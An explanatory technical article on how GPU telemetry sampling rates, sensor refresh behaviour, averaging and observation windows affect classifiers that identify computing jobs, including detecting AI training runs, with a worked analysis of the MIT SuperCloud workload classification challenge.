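# How sampling rate and observation time affect the classification of computing jobs from hardware telemetry

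## What sampling rate and observation time do to a telemetry record

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs thousands of arithmetic operations at once. Manufacturers first designed GPUs to draw images, and supercomputers and data centres now use them for scientific simulation and artificial intelligence. Supercomputer users submit work as jobs. A job consists of a program and a request for processors, memory and running time. It waits in a queue until the scheduler, the software that divides up the machine, finds enough free processors. A job might use a single GPU for ten minutes to simulate a molecule, or ten thousand GPUs for weeks to train a language model.

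Sensors in and around the chips measure each chip's power draw, temperature, memory in use and utilization (how busy it is). Telemetry is the record of these measurements over time. It contains none of the program's code or data, but a classifier can often infer the kind of job from it because different kinds, such as a molecular simulation and a language model, load a chip in different ways. Researchers build a classifier by fitting a statistical rule to recordings of jobs whose type they know, then apply the rule to new recordings.

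A computing centre can use such a classifier to catch someone mining cryptocurrency on its machines. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead considers an outside inspector who needs to know whether a data centre is training a large AI model and cannot trust the owner's word. Both users must decide how often to read each sensor, whether to keep every reading, and how long to watch before deciding what is running. Every extra reading takes up bandwidth and storage. How much information a sparser or shorter record loses depends on the speed of the events that distinguish one job from another.

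### How researchers score a classifier

Accuracy is the share of cases that the classifier gets right. It can mislead when one class is rare. If 50 of 1,000 jobs are AI training, a program that labels every job "not training" is 95% accurate but finds none of the training jobs. Accuracy also depends on the number of classes. Random guessing is right half the time with two equally common classes and 5% of the time with twenty.

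The F1 score is harder to inflate in this way. For a given class, precision is the share of jobs the classifier assigns to the class that belong there, and recall is the share of jobs in the class that it correctly identifies. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all classes, with rare and common classes weighted equally. The program that never predicts "training" scores about 0.97 on the common class and 0 on the rare one, so its macro-F1 is 0.49.

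For an inspector, the false-alarm rate matters as much as either. It is the share of cases without the target activity that a detector flags anyway. Kimpson and colleagues first set their detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of five-minute windows without a large training run, then count how many training windows it catches. A day contains 288 such windows, so a site with no large training runs would set off about three false alarms a day.

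The same classifier can have very different precision depending on what share of the jobs are training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports an accuracy of 98.2%, a macro-F1 of 0.982, a precision of 97.4%, a recall of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.1% for a classifier that separates AI training from everything else. Most of the recordings, 867 of 1,404, were of training. At the same recall and false-alarm rate, in the example with 50 training jobs in 1,000, the classifier would find 49 of the 50 but also flag 29 other jobs, so its precision would drop to about 63%.

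### Fewer readings, averaged readings and less time

The sampling rate is the number of readings per second, in hertz (Hz), and its inverse is the sampling interval. The observation window is the period whose readings the classifier uses for one decision. The number of readings in a window is the rate times the duration, so sixty readings can cover one minute at 1 Hz or one hour at one reading a minute. The one-minute record can show changes that take a few seconds, but it ends before most of the job has happened. The one-hour record may include the job's loading, its main work and several saves to disk, but it misses whatever happens in the minute between readings.

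People often speak of "coarser" telemetry without saying which of three changes they mean.

- **Fewer instantaneous readings.** The sensor still captures single moments, only further apart. Researchers can imitate this with an existing recording by keeping, say, every tenth value and discarding the rest, which is known as decimation.
- **Averaging.** The monitoring system reads the sensor often, but stores one aggregate for each interval, such as the mean or the maximum.
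- **Less observation time.** The readings stay as frequent and as exact as before, but the record is shorter.

Decimation and averaging can both leave one number a minute, but they lose different information. If a GPU's power swings between 700 and 490 watts, the sparse instantaneous readings left by decimation will still include values near 700 and 490. They preserve the spread of the power draw but lose the order in which it rose and fell. One-minute means lose both, because each is close to the overall average. Storing the minimum and maximum with each mean would restore the spread but not the order, and would take three times the storage.

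Averaging also blurs the boundaries between activities. Computer architects met this problem when they tried to divide programs into phases of similar behaviour so that they could adapt the hardware to each phase. Criswell and Adegbija (2019), in *A Survey of Phase Classification Techniques for Characterizing Variable Application Behavior*, explain that short intervals catch small phases that long ones can obscure, but need more storage and computation. A change of phase may also fall in the middle of a fixed-length interval. Suppose a GPU's power drops from 600 to 100 watts for 30 seconds. If the drop falls inside a single one-minute interval, the stored mean is 350 watts, a level at which the GPU never ran. If it is split equally between two intervals, the record contains two values of 475 watts and looks like a longer, shallower dip.

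### The time scales of a job

The fastest events are kernels, which are single computations that the host computer sends to the GPU, such as the multiplication of two matrices. *FinGraV* (Singhania, Aga and Ibrahim, 2024) measured matrix multiplication and communication kernels on AMD's MI300X GPU. The kernels' run times ranged from well under a millisecond to a few milliseconds, and the paper's recommended measuring procedure covers kernels as short as 25 microseconds. A power sensor that reports every few tens of milliseconds can miss such a kernel entirely. Even the internal logger used in the study, which recorded one value per millisecond, was slow enough to distort the result. Each value was the mean of several instantaneous readings from the preceding millisecond, so a short kernel that followed an idle period appeared to draw less power than it did. The reading reached the correct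 level only after the kernel had run often enough to fill the whole millisecond. Ignoring this effect could make an energy estimate wrong by as much as 80%.

Kernels are also hard to detect in power measurements taken far from the GPU. A GPU can change its power within microseconds, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), but its power supply smooths the current it draws, and the load of a whole facility takes at least roughly 50 milliseconds to ramp. A faster meter at the building's input would not recover the rapid changes that the power supply has smoothed out.

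The next time scale is that of an iteration in AI training. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, over many thousands of iterations. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes one iteration on a large cluster, using production data from Microsoft. Each GPU runs the model on its own portion of a small batch of data (the forward pass), then calculates the direction in which each weight should move (the backward pass). The GPUs exchange and combine these results, and each applies the same optimizer update, which changes the weights. No GPU can start the next iteration until all have finished the exchange. Power is close to the GPU's rated maximum during the computation and can fall close to its idle level during the exchange. The frequency at which this cycle repeats is the iteration cadence. Inference,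 the use of a finished model to answer requests, has no optimizer update and no such exchange.

Once a second is a reasonable first guess for how often a training job's power cycles, but reported rates vary. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled training power around a cycle near 1 Hz because reports from grid monitoring had linked AI data centres to oscillations near that frequency. Choukse and colleagues describe swings that occur anywhere from about once a second to once every tens of seconds, and the energy in the power trace they analyse is concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes iterations of one to ten seconds for language models on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* cites a yearlong record from the American utility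 Dominion that contains a cycle of about 0.40 Hz, or one every 2.5 seconds. A sampling rate that is ample for a ten-second iteration can therefore be too slow for a one-second iteration.

Loading takes far longer. Li, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *BootSeer*, followed more than 28,000 training jobs on one of ByteDance's clusters for a week and timed each stage between the request for GPUs and the first iteration. Fetching the software image took 20 to 40 seconds, setting up the environment 100 to 300, and initializing the model another 100 to 200. Jobs with more than 100 GPUs typically needed six to seven minutes in all. A one-minute window that opened when the GPUs were assigned would close before many of these jobs had begun training. Small jobs start faster, so the problem is worst for large jobs, which an inspector would care about most. A job may also start up many times. One job on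 4,864 GPUs went through 26 full start-ups in 21 hours, ten of them for debugging.

Training is also interrupted when the program periodically writes a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state from which it can resume after a failure. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that a cluster's load drops sharply every few seconds as iterations end, and every few minutes because of checkpoints, restarts and faults. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) includes a plot of GPU power during training in which only the checkpoints stand out, with power steady while the model trains and falling quickly while it saves. Power could still be swinging within each iteration, because a fast cycle looks flat when it is sampled slowly or averaged.

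Memory use is the steadiest signal of all, mainly because of how software reserves memory. The memory that a training run actually needs goes up and down within every iteration. *Efficient Memory Management for GPU-based Deep Learning Systems* (2019) found that, for an image-recognition network, it rises through the forward pass, peaks at its end and falls through the backward pass, in nearly the same pattern each time. These changes don't show up in outside monitoring because PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, requests memory from the GPU in large blocks and keeps them for reuse after the program has finished with their contents. PyTorch's *CUDA semantics*, the library's guide to running on NVIDIA chips, warns that this idle memory still shows as used in NVIDIA's monitoring tool. The library requests another block only when the ones it has are too small, as *xMem* (2025)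 explains, so the total climbs during the first iterations and then tends to stay level. For most of a run, one reading every ten minutes gives much the same memory figure as ten readings a second.

### What happens to a 0.9 Hz cycle

Suppose a training job's power rises and falls 0.9 times a second. A monitor must take more than two readings per cycle to record the cycle at its true frequency, so the frequency must be below half the sampling rate, a limit called the Nyquist frequency. At 20 readings a second the limit is 10 Hz, which is high enough to record the 0.9 Hz cycle correctly, but at one reading a second it falls to 0.5 Hz, which is too low.

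The 0.9 Hz cycle still appears in the record, but at a lower frequency. The power completes nine tenths of a cycle between readings, so each reading falls at a point a tenth of a cycle earlier than the last, and after ten readings the sequence repeats. The record therefore contains a smooth cycle with a period of ten seconds, or 0.1 Hz. This appearance of a fast cycle as a slower one is called aliasing. In general, the false frequency is the distance from the true frequency to the nearest multiple of the sampling rate. A cycle of 1.1 Hz would also appear at 0.1 Hz, as would a training run whose iterations really take ten seconds, and the three cases could not be distinguished from the readings. A cycle of exactly 1 Hz would appear at 0 Hz, as constant power, because every reading would fall at the same point in the cycle.

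Aliasing keeps the full height of the swing and gives it the wrong frequency. Averaging works the other way, by shrinking the swing. The mean of a sine wave of frequency f over an interval of τ seconds has an amplitude smaller than the original by the factor

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|.

Kimpson and colleagues use the same expression to model a power meter. The factor is close to 1 when the interval covers a small part of a cycle. It is zero when the interval covers a whole number of cycles, because the high and low parts cancel exactly. For longer intervals it never exceeds 1/(πfτ). At 0.9 Hz, a swing of 100 watts either side of the mean shrinks to 70 watts when averaged over 0.5 seconds and to 11 watts over one second. Over 60 seconds it cancels completely because exactly 54 cycles fit, and at a frequency slightly off 0.9 Hz at most 0.6 watts remain.

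Most real records involve both effects, since a system that stores one-second means normally stores one of them per second.

| Record | Where the 0.9 Hz cycle appears | Amplitude left |
|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous readings, 20 a second | 0.9 Hz | 100% |
| Instantaneous readings, 1 a second | 0.1 Hz | 100% |
| Half-second means, 2 a second | 0.9 Hz | 70% |
| One-second means, 1 a second | 0.1 Hz | 11% |
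| One-minute means, 1 a minute | no usable cycle | at most 0.6% |

Engineers can prevent aliasing with a filter that removes everything above the Nyquist frequency before the meter takes its readings. Plain averaging is a poor filter for this, because one-second means still pass about half the amplitude of a 0.6 Hz cycle, which then appears at 0.4 Hz. A sharper filter would protect a slow signal from contamination, but it would also remove aliased cycles, which a detector may be able to use as evidence that some regular rhythm exists. Polling faster than the sensor refreshes doesn't help, because the sensor only returns the same value again.

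Observation time determines how finely a record can separate one frequency from another. A window of T seconds has a frequency resolution of about 1/T, which is roughly 0.003 Hz for five minutes, 0.017 Hz for one minute and 0.2 Hz for five seconds. Five seconds is too short to tell a 0.9 Hz cycle from a 1.0 Hz cycle, because the two drift apart by only half a cycle in that time. In the simulations of Kimpson and colleagues, the length of each iteration varies at random by about 10%, which spreads a 1 Hz cadence over a band about 0.06 Hz wide. Beyond about 16 seconds, a longer window therefore captures more cycles but does not make the spectral peak any narrower.

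The two sixty-reading records cannot both capture the same cycle at its true frequency. One minute at 1 Hz covers cycles with periods from two seconds to one minute, while one hour at one reading a minute covers periods from two minutes to one hour.

Low sampling rates and short observation windows usually have little effect on mean power and memory use. Averaging leaves the overall mean unchanged, and sparse instantaneous readings estimate it with some scatter, which is usually small. For example, if a GPU draws 700 watts for 70% of each iteration and 490 watts for the rest, its mean is 637 watts. Because real iterations are slightly irregular, readings a minute apart fall at more or less random points in the cycle, and the average of sixty of them will typically be within about 12 watts of the true mean. A shorter window also preserves the mean, unless it falls entirely within loading or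 a checkpoint.

### Level and rhythm

Some jobs differ in level. For example, one fills the GPU's memory and keeps the GPU near full power, while another uses a tenth of the memory and half the power. Others differ only in how their readings change over time. Rahman and Tajdari built their classifier around this difference. Its first stage decides whether a job is AI and relies heavily on levels, such as peak memory and power draw. Its second stage separates training from inference using measures of shape and periodicity, without absolute levels. They removed the levels partly to stop the classifier from memorizing the power and memory levels of particular chips and models, so the design doesn't show that levels are useless for separating training from inference, and they report that power draw helps.

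A separate test in the same work suggests why levels alone can fail to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations that were not training, and 101 of them (35.3%) fell within the training range for arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. If a training job and an inference job occupy the same amount of memory and draw the same mean power, their one-minute means over an hour will be practically identical.

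## How often the sensors inside a GPU refresh

A monitoring program can read a GPU's power 100 times a second but record only ten new values in that time, because the sensor refreshes more slowly than the program reads it. In *Maximum Sampling Rate of GPU Power Measurement using NVML*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes a loop that collected 274,394 power readings from a Tesla K40m in 100 seconds. The user suspected, probably correctly, that many were repeats. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) found in *Part-Time Power Measurements* that the K40's power reading changes about every 15 milliseconds. At that rate, the sensor would have produced about 6,700 values in 100 seconds, and the loop would have read each one about 41 times.

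*Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps in recording a chip's power draw, each of which runs at its own rate. The sensor takes a measurement. The driver, the software through which the operating system controls the GPU, then makes the newest measurement available to programs. Finally, the monitoring program polls the driver, reading whatever value it last published. Polling does not trigger a new measurement, so a program that polls too fast records the same measurement more than once, while one that polls too slowly misses some measurements.

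McDaniel and colleagues studied two supercomputers with AMD chips and found that the sensors' refresh rate limited some measurements, while the speed of the monitoring program limited others. The power counters that Cray builds into each node (a single computer within the machine) refresh every 100 milliseconds, so faster polling returned repeated values. The GPUs' own energy counters refresh every millisecond, but the monitoring program couldn't read them that often because it had to read and log 24 sensors on every node. A one-millisecond refresh should capture cycles as short as two milliseconds (a Nyquist frequency of 500 Hz), but aliasing began on the MI250X GPU once cycles were shorter than about four milliseconds.

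The sampling rate given for a telemetry dataset is usually the polling rate. The recording can't capture new sensor readings more often than this, and may capture them far less often.

### Finding the refresh period with a square wave

NVIDIA has published little about how its power sensors work, so Yang and colleagues inferred it from the readings of more than 70 GPUs. They wrote a program that alternates between heavy arithmetic and sleep, so the true power follows a square wave of known height and period. For the cards they had physical access to, they also placed a meter between the power supply and the GPU and took 5,000 readings a second. They compared the true power with the output of nvidia-smi, the command-line tool that reads the sensors through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML).

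To find the refresh period, they set the square wave to repeat every 20 milliseconds, so that the power kept changing, and polled the sensor rapidly. They timed how long each reported value stayed the same. The median was 20 milliseconds on the V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017, and 101 milliseconds on its successor, the A100.

A step from idle to full load shows whether a GPU's power reading is a long average. On some GPUs, the reported power jumped at the next refresh. On others, it rose in a straight line for one second, as an average over the preceding second must. For example, 0.3 seconds after the step, 30% of that second is at full load, so the reading has risen 30% of the way.

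Neither test shows how much of each refresh period the sensor measures, so Yang and colleagues ran a square-wave load with the same period as the refresh, 100 milliseconds. A sensor that averages over the whole period should give a constant value halfway between high and low, and the RTX 3090, a gaming card, did so. An instantaneous sensor should report only the high and low values. The A100's readings instead moved gradually between the two. The load's period was slightly off 100 milliseconds, so a short measuring window shifted along the wave with each refresh and sometimes included part of the high phase and part of the low.

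They estimated the length of this window by running loads at six other ratios to the refresh period, calculating what the sensor would have reported for different window lengths, and choosing the length that fitted best. The A100's window was 25 milliseconds. The A100 and the H100 therefore measure their power only 25% of the time and miss the other 75 milliseconds of each period. The V100 measures its power for 10 of every 20 milliseconds.

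These gaps matter most when the load repeats about as often as the sensor updates. When Yang and colleagues ran the same short computation four times in a row on an A100, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts. For a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds, energy estimates had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Inserting pauses of 25 milliseconds, which shifted the load relative to the measuring window, reduced this to below 5%. The gaps affect a training job that repeats about once a second much less, because about ten measurements fall at different points in each cycle. But with ten new values a second, the Nyquist frequency is only 5 Hz.

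### Averaged and instantaneous power

Drivers released before the end of March 2023 reported a single power value, which on the RTX 3090 and most related cards was the average over the last second. Yang and colleagues found that driver version 530 shortened the averaging period to 100 milliseconds. Later versions returned to one second and provided the 100-millisecond average as a separate "instant" option. If a computing centre had installed each version in turn without changing its polling rate, the power readings for the same job would have gone from smooth to jagged and back to smooth.

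NVIDIA's current documentation still offers both average and instantaneous power readings. It defines average power as the mean over the last second, available on GPUs from the A100's generation onward, except those with the A100's own chip. It defines instantaneous power as the last measured value, without specifying how long a measurement lasts. *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) reports that even with the instantaneous option, new values arrive only about 10 times a second, which is one reason the team built an external probe that takes 20,000 measurements a second. *Kareus* (2026), a system for saving energy in AI training, still assumes an interval of about 100 milliseconds and repeats each piece of work for five seconds to get a stable energy figure.

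Newer hardware does not always measure for a larger share of the time. On the GH200, which combines a GPU and a CPU in one package, Yang and colleagues found that the sensor measured for only 20 of every 100 milliseconds. The "instant" reading also rose when only the CPU was busy, so it did not measure the GPU alone. NVIDIA's documentation now lists separate readings for the GPU and the whole module. The study predates Blackwell GPUs, so its numbers can't be assumed to apply to them.

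The table gives the refresh periods and measuring windows that Yang and colleagues found. Its last column gives the averaging formula's result for the 0.9 Hz training cycle considered earlier.

| GPU and power reading | New value every | Time each value covers | Amplitude of a 0.9 Hz cycle left |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms | 100% |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms | 100% |
| RTX 3090, instantaneous | 100 ms | 100 ms | 99% |
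| H100, instantaneous | 100 ms | 25 ms | 100% |
| H100, averaged (the default) | 100 ms | 1 s | 11% |
| GH200, instantaneous | 100 ms | 20 ms | 100% |

On an H100, then, choosing the wrong reading distorts a one-second training rhythm more than partial sampling does, and faster polling cannot correct it. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) polled NVML's one-second average nominally every 50 milliseconds and treated the result only as a smoothed diagnostic. Such a record would keep 76% of the amplitude of a 0.4 Hz cycle but less than a quarter of the amplitude of any cycle faster than 1 Hz.

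*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of power recordings from language models, reports which power field was polled and how often. Most of the recordings have a nominal interval of 100 milliseconds, but one example from an H100 uses a different field and an interval of 20 milliseconds. If that GPU refreshed its power reading every 100 milliseconds, as the H100s in the 2023 tests did, each value would appear about five times in a row.

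### Recovering mean power from an energy counter

Many GPUs also keep a cumulative energy counter, which works like a household electricity meter. It holds a running total in joules, and a program that reads it at times t₁ and t₂ can calculate the mean power in between:

mean power = (E₂ − E₁) / (t₂ − t₁).

If a GPU's energy counter rises by 38,220 joules in 60 seconds, the GPU drew an average of 637 watts. It could have drawn 637 watts throughout or swung between 700 and 490 watts. Polling the counter slowly therefore still captures all the energy used between polls, but doesn't show when the GPU used it.

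McDaniel and colleagues used the same calculation, but with readings only a few milliseconds apart, to get around the smoothing in AMD's reported power. When they switched an MI250X from idle to full load, the reported average took a few seconds to catch up, while power calculated from the energy counter followed within milliseconds. This lag determines how much of a short burst is usable, because they trust a reading only after the sensor's delay and rise time have passed, and only until one delay and one fall time before the burst ends. On the MI300A, AMD's reported power takes about half a second to rise, so if it falls as slowly, a one-second burst has almost no usable readings.

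Researchers disagree about how far to trust NVIDIA's counter. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) treats it as an exact total computed in hardware, and notes that data-centre GPUs have it but many workstation and consumer cards don't. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) warns that naive use is unreliable on the A100 and H100 because their sensors sample only about a quarter of the runtime. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) reads the counter every 0.1 seconds but compares results only within one machine, where a constant error would cancel.

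The 25% figure comes from tests of the power reading, so it may not apply to the counter. Even if the counter has the same gaps, a one-minute total would be based on about 600 short measurements spread across the minute. The average calculated from that total should be close to the true average unless the job repeats in step with the sensor.

### One reading a minute at RWTH Aachen

RWTH Aachen University monitors 52 nodes of its supercomputer, each with four H100s, once a minute. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues analysed four weeks of these records in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (2026). They calculated power from the energy counter, so each value is an average over the whole minute. A single instantaneous reading would have covered 25 milliseconds, or 0.04% of the minute.

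Their comparison of two utilization measurements shows the same difference. nvidia-smi reports the share of a recent sample period in which the GPU was running any kernel, and NVIDIA says that period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second. If a GPU works for 40 seconds of each minute and idles for the rest, a reading once a minute will usually be either 100% or 0%. GPM, a newer part of NVML available from the H100's generation onwards, uses counters that accumulate continuously, and would report 67%. In the Aachen data, the correlation with power was 0.86 for GPM's utilization and 0.79 for nvidia-smi's.

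Counters can also be misleading, because GPM reports how busy the GPU's processing units are as a share of clock cycles, and the clock slows down when the GPU is idle. If a GPU is fully busy for 30 seconds at 1,980 MHz and then idle for 30 seconds at 345 MHz, 85% of its cycles are busy, though it worked only half the time. Wassermann and colleagues corrected for this with clock readings from nvidia-smi and checked the results against a detailed profiling tool. The correction reduced the average error from 28 to 2 percentage points for one such measure and from 9 to 1 for another.

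The correction is less precise for short jobs, because the clock readings are single samples taken once a minute. Wassermann and colleagues consider one-minute data good enough for jobs that run for two hours and are inactive for at most 20% of the time. A two-hour job yields 120 clock readings, which can estimate a 20% idle share with a standard error of about 4 percentage points if the readings are independent. A ten-minute job yields only ten readings, which raises the standard error to about 13 points.

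### Different limits for different signals

Values polled at the same moment cover different stretches of time. When a program polls once a second, the averaged power covers the whole second, but the data rate between the GPU and its host computer covers only the last 20 milliseconds, according to NVIDIA's documentation. A half-second transfer that ends just before those 20 milliseconds therefore affects the power value but not the data rate.

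*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mismatch between two signals that NVIDIA combines to estimate a GPU's efficiency. The hardware averages the activity of the tensor cores, which multiply matrices, over the collection interval, but only up to 30 seconds, so a monitor that collects it once a minute does not get a true one-minute mean. The clock frequency is an instantaneous sample, and on an H100 under steady load it ranged from about 1,200 to 1,560 MHz. In a 50-minute test on the newer GB200, sampling every 30 seconds instead of every second missed rapid changes in the clock, but it changed the efficiency estimate by less than 0.22 percentage points because the errors averaged out.

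A classifier may learn the sensor's behaviour along with the job's. If researchers train one on A100 recordings, in which a large, regular power swing indicates AI training, and then apply it to H100s that report one-second averages, it could mistake AI training for a steadier kind of work. The averaging would shrink a 0.9 Hz swing to about a ninth of its height. Sensors also differ in the absolute power they report. Yang and colleagues found that most cards' readings were within 5% of the true power, so two H100s that both draw 700 watts could give readings up to 70 watts apart.

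The polling rate is therefore not enough to judge a dataset, because the GPU model, the driver version and the exact power field also affect what it contains. If these details are missing, the 2023 refresh test can still find the refresh period from an existing recording by measuring how long a value typically stays the same. This works as long as the load was changing and the polling was faster than the sensor's refresh rate.

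## MIT SuperCloud jobs seen for one minute at nine readings a second

The V100 GPU's power reading changes every 20 milliseconds, so a program that reads it every 100 milliseconds gets a fresh measurement each time. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used the 100-millisecond interval to monitor its SuperCloud cluster in 2021. The cluster has 448 V100s, two in each node. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitoring program that starts and stops with each job and reads all of the job's GPUs through nvidia-smi.

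Most of the recordings come from users' jobs, and the dataset doesn't identify what those jobs were running. The MIT team also ran 3,430 jobs of its own, using well-known neural networks. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) turned these jobs into a public challenge, in which entrants use about one minute of readings from one GPU to name the network that the job is training. MIT set a target of 95% accuracy.

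The jobs fall into 26 classes, so random guessing would be right about 4% of the time. Twenty classes are image networks, including nine closely related versions of U-Net, which outlines objects in pictures. Two are language models, and four are graph networks, which work on data such as molecules. The graph networks account for only 131 of the 3,430 jobs, so a classifier could misclassify all of them and still reach about 96% accuracy if all jobs used similar numbers of GPUs. Tang and colleagues report accuracy but not macro-F1, which would reveal such a failure.

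Each one-minute recording contains 540 readings of seven signals: GPU utilization, memory utilization, free memory, used memory, chip temperature, memory temperature, and power draw. Free and used memory add up to a nearly constant total, so there are effectively six independent signals. Readings taken exactly 100 milliseconds apart would cover 54 seconds, but Tang and colleagues describe the window as approximately 60 seconds, which means nine readings a second. The Nyquist frequency is therefore 4.5 Hz, high enough to record a training cycle of about 1 Hz. The utilization signal is blurrier than the power signal because nvidia-smi computes it over a longer period.

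Few operators collect data much faster than nine readings a second. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of an A100 cluster, explains in its list of limitations that it used 10 Hz because NVIDIA's cluster-monitoring tool goes no higher.

### The first minute and the middle minute

Tang and colleagues cut windows from three places in each run: the first minute, the middle minute and a minute starting at a random point. They repeated the random draw five times. The sampling rate, window length and signals stayed the same, so differences in accuracy should come mainly from the window's position.

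They tried several classifiers. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the class. A support vector machine (SVM) separates classes with boundaries chosen to leave the widest margin between them. Both received a compressed version of the recording, either principal components or covariances, which the next part explains. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence step by step, received all the readings in order.

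| Classifier and input | First minute | Middle minute | Random minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, covariances | 81.80% | 93.02% | 90.0–90.9% |
| Random forest, principal components | 83.17% | 89.76% | 85.6–86.7% |
| SVM, principal components | 82.13% | 80.84% | 75.3–76.8% |
| SVM, covariances | 67.24% | 73.21% | 70.6–71.7% |
| LSTM, all readings in order | 82.57% | 92.09% | 90.8% |

The random forest on covariances made 2.6 times as many errors in the first minute as in the middle. Nine of the ten combinations of classifier and input that Tang and colleagues tested at all three positions, including five larger or modified neural networks, did worst on the first minute. They suggest that the GPU's activity at the start comes partly from loading and preparing data, which may look similar whichever network the job will train.

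The datasets also differ slightly in size, with 18,238 recordings in the first-minute set and 17,767 in the middle-minute set. Even if the 471 extra recordings were all impossible to classify, they would lower the first-minute accuracy by less than three percentage points, which is too little to explain the eleven-point gap.

Temperature readings may also make the middle minute more useful for classification than the first. A GPU warms up gradually, so its temperature halfway through a run carries a little information about how hard it was working in the minutes before the window. In the first minute, its temperature still depends partly on what it was doing before the job began.

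Results for random windows fall between those for first and middle minutes, probably because some random windows include loading. If every random window were as hard to classify as either a first minute or a middle minute, about 23% would have to be the harder kind to produce the average of 90.5%.

Loading probably has a larger effect on bigger jobs, such as those on ByteDance's cluster that needed several minutes to begin training. A classifier identified 82% of the MIT jobs from the first minute, so those jobs must have started faster or differed more while loading.

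The SVM on principal components is the exception, scoring best on the first minute. Its lead over the middle minute is only 1.3 points, which could be luck, since with about 3,600 test recordings chance alone gives each score a standard error of roughly 0.65 points. Its lead over the random windows is more than five points, which is too large to be luck.

Tang and colleagues don't explain the exception, but it may come from how principal component analysis handles time. The method treats each recording as a row of 3,780 numbers, finds the patterns along which these rows vary most, and describes each recording by how strongly it contains each pattern. Tang and colleagues tried keeping between 28 and 512 patterns. Each number has a fixed place in the row, so the 200th power reading of one recording lines up with the 200th of another. In a first-minute window, that reading always falls about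 22 seconds after the start, and events such as the end of loading line up between runs of the same network. In a window from a random point, two identical training runs can be half a cycle apart, with one at high power wherever the other is at low power.

The random forest's scores fit this explanation. It scored 1.4 points higher with principal components than with covariances on the first minute of a job, but 3.3 points lower on a minute from the middle and about 4 points lower on a minute chosen at random.

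### Twenty-eight numbers in place of 3,780

The covariance method starts by standardizing each signal: it subtracts the average across the training recordings and divides by the standard deviation, so that watts and degrees are on the same scale. The result is a table M with 540 rows, one for each moment, and seven columns, one for each signal. Tang and colleagues then calculate MᵀM, a seven-by-seven matrix. Its entry for signals j and k is

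Σₜ zₜⱼ zₜₖ,

where zₜⱼ is the standardized value of signal j at moment t. To get the entry for power and temperature, for example, one multiplies the two values at each moment and adds up the 540 products. The entry for power and temperature is the same as the entry for temperature and power, so only 28 of the 49 entries are distinct: seven for single signals and 21 for pairs. The recording shrinks by a factor of 135, which would also save storage.

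Reordering the 540 standardized rows would leave all 28 numbers in the sum unchanged. The matrix therefore doesn't show how fast the power cycles, whether it rises before or after the temperature, or whether a drop in power came as one 20-second pause or twenty one-second pauses. It does show how widely each signal varies and which signals are high or low at the same moment.

It also retains information about levels, because Tang and colleagues' formula subtracts only the average across runs, whereas a true covariance subtracts each run's own average. Suppose power averages 150 watts across all runs, with a standard deviation of 50. A run at a constant 200 watts has a standardized value of +1 throughout, so its power entry is 540. The entry is also 540 for a run at a constant 100 watts, whose standardized value is −1 throughout, and for a run that alternates equally between 100 and 200 watts.

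The pairs can separate these cases. If all three runs use a steady amount of memory, one standard deviation above average, the entry for power and memory is 540 for the first run, −540 for the second and 0 for the third. The classifier can then detect that the third run's power swings, but not whether it swings once a second or once a minute.

The random forest scored 93.02% on the middle minute using these 28 numbers, while the LSTM scored 92.09% using every reading in order. On random minutes the two were practically equal. The LSTM's scores may be slightly high, because Tang and colleagues report its best validation score during training. A classifier can therefore score high on this task without knowing the order of the readings, evidently because the 26 networks differ enough in their memory use, power and utilization for it to recognize most of them.

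The comparison is weaker evidence that the order of the readings contains nothing useful. Some larger neural networks in the same study scored as low as 64%, which suggests that the team had not found the best way to train them. A better sequence model might extract useful information from the timing that the LSTM did not. The test also included only training jobs, so no classifier had to distinguish training from inference, where the order could matter much more.

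Tang and colleagues also tried to find out which of the 28 numbers were most useful. They trained XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the last, on one set of random minutes and got 88.47%. Two of the three most important entries were for GPU utilization alone and power alone. They list the third as the covariance of GPU and CPU utilization, but the data contain no CPU signal, so they probably meant GPU and memory utilization. Each entry combines a signal's level with its fluctuations, so the ranking doesn't show whether the trees used a network's typical power or the size of its fluctuations.

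### Ten seconds, a hundred seconds and the whole run

A one-minute window covers a quarter of a four-minute job, which was about the median length of users' GPU jobs on SuperCloud, but less than 0.1% of a job that runs for a day. In September 2022, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, tested whether a classifier does better when its input covers the whole run. They used 19,481 GPU recordings from the same 3,430 jobs and prepared the input in three ways, each with N set to 100 or 1,000:

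- N consecutive readings from the start, the middle or a random point.
- The whole run divided into N equal windows, with either the mean or the standard deviation of each signal in each window.
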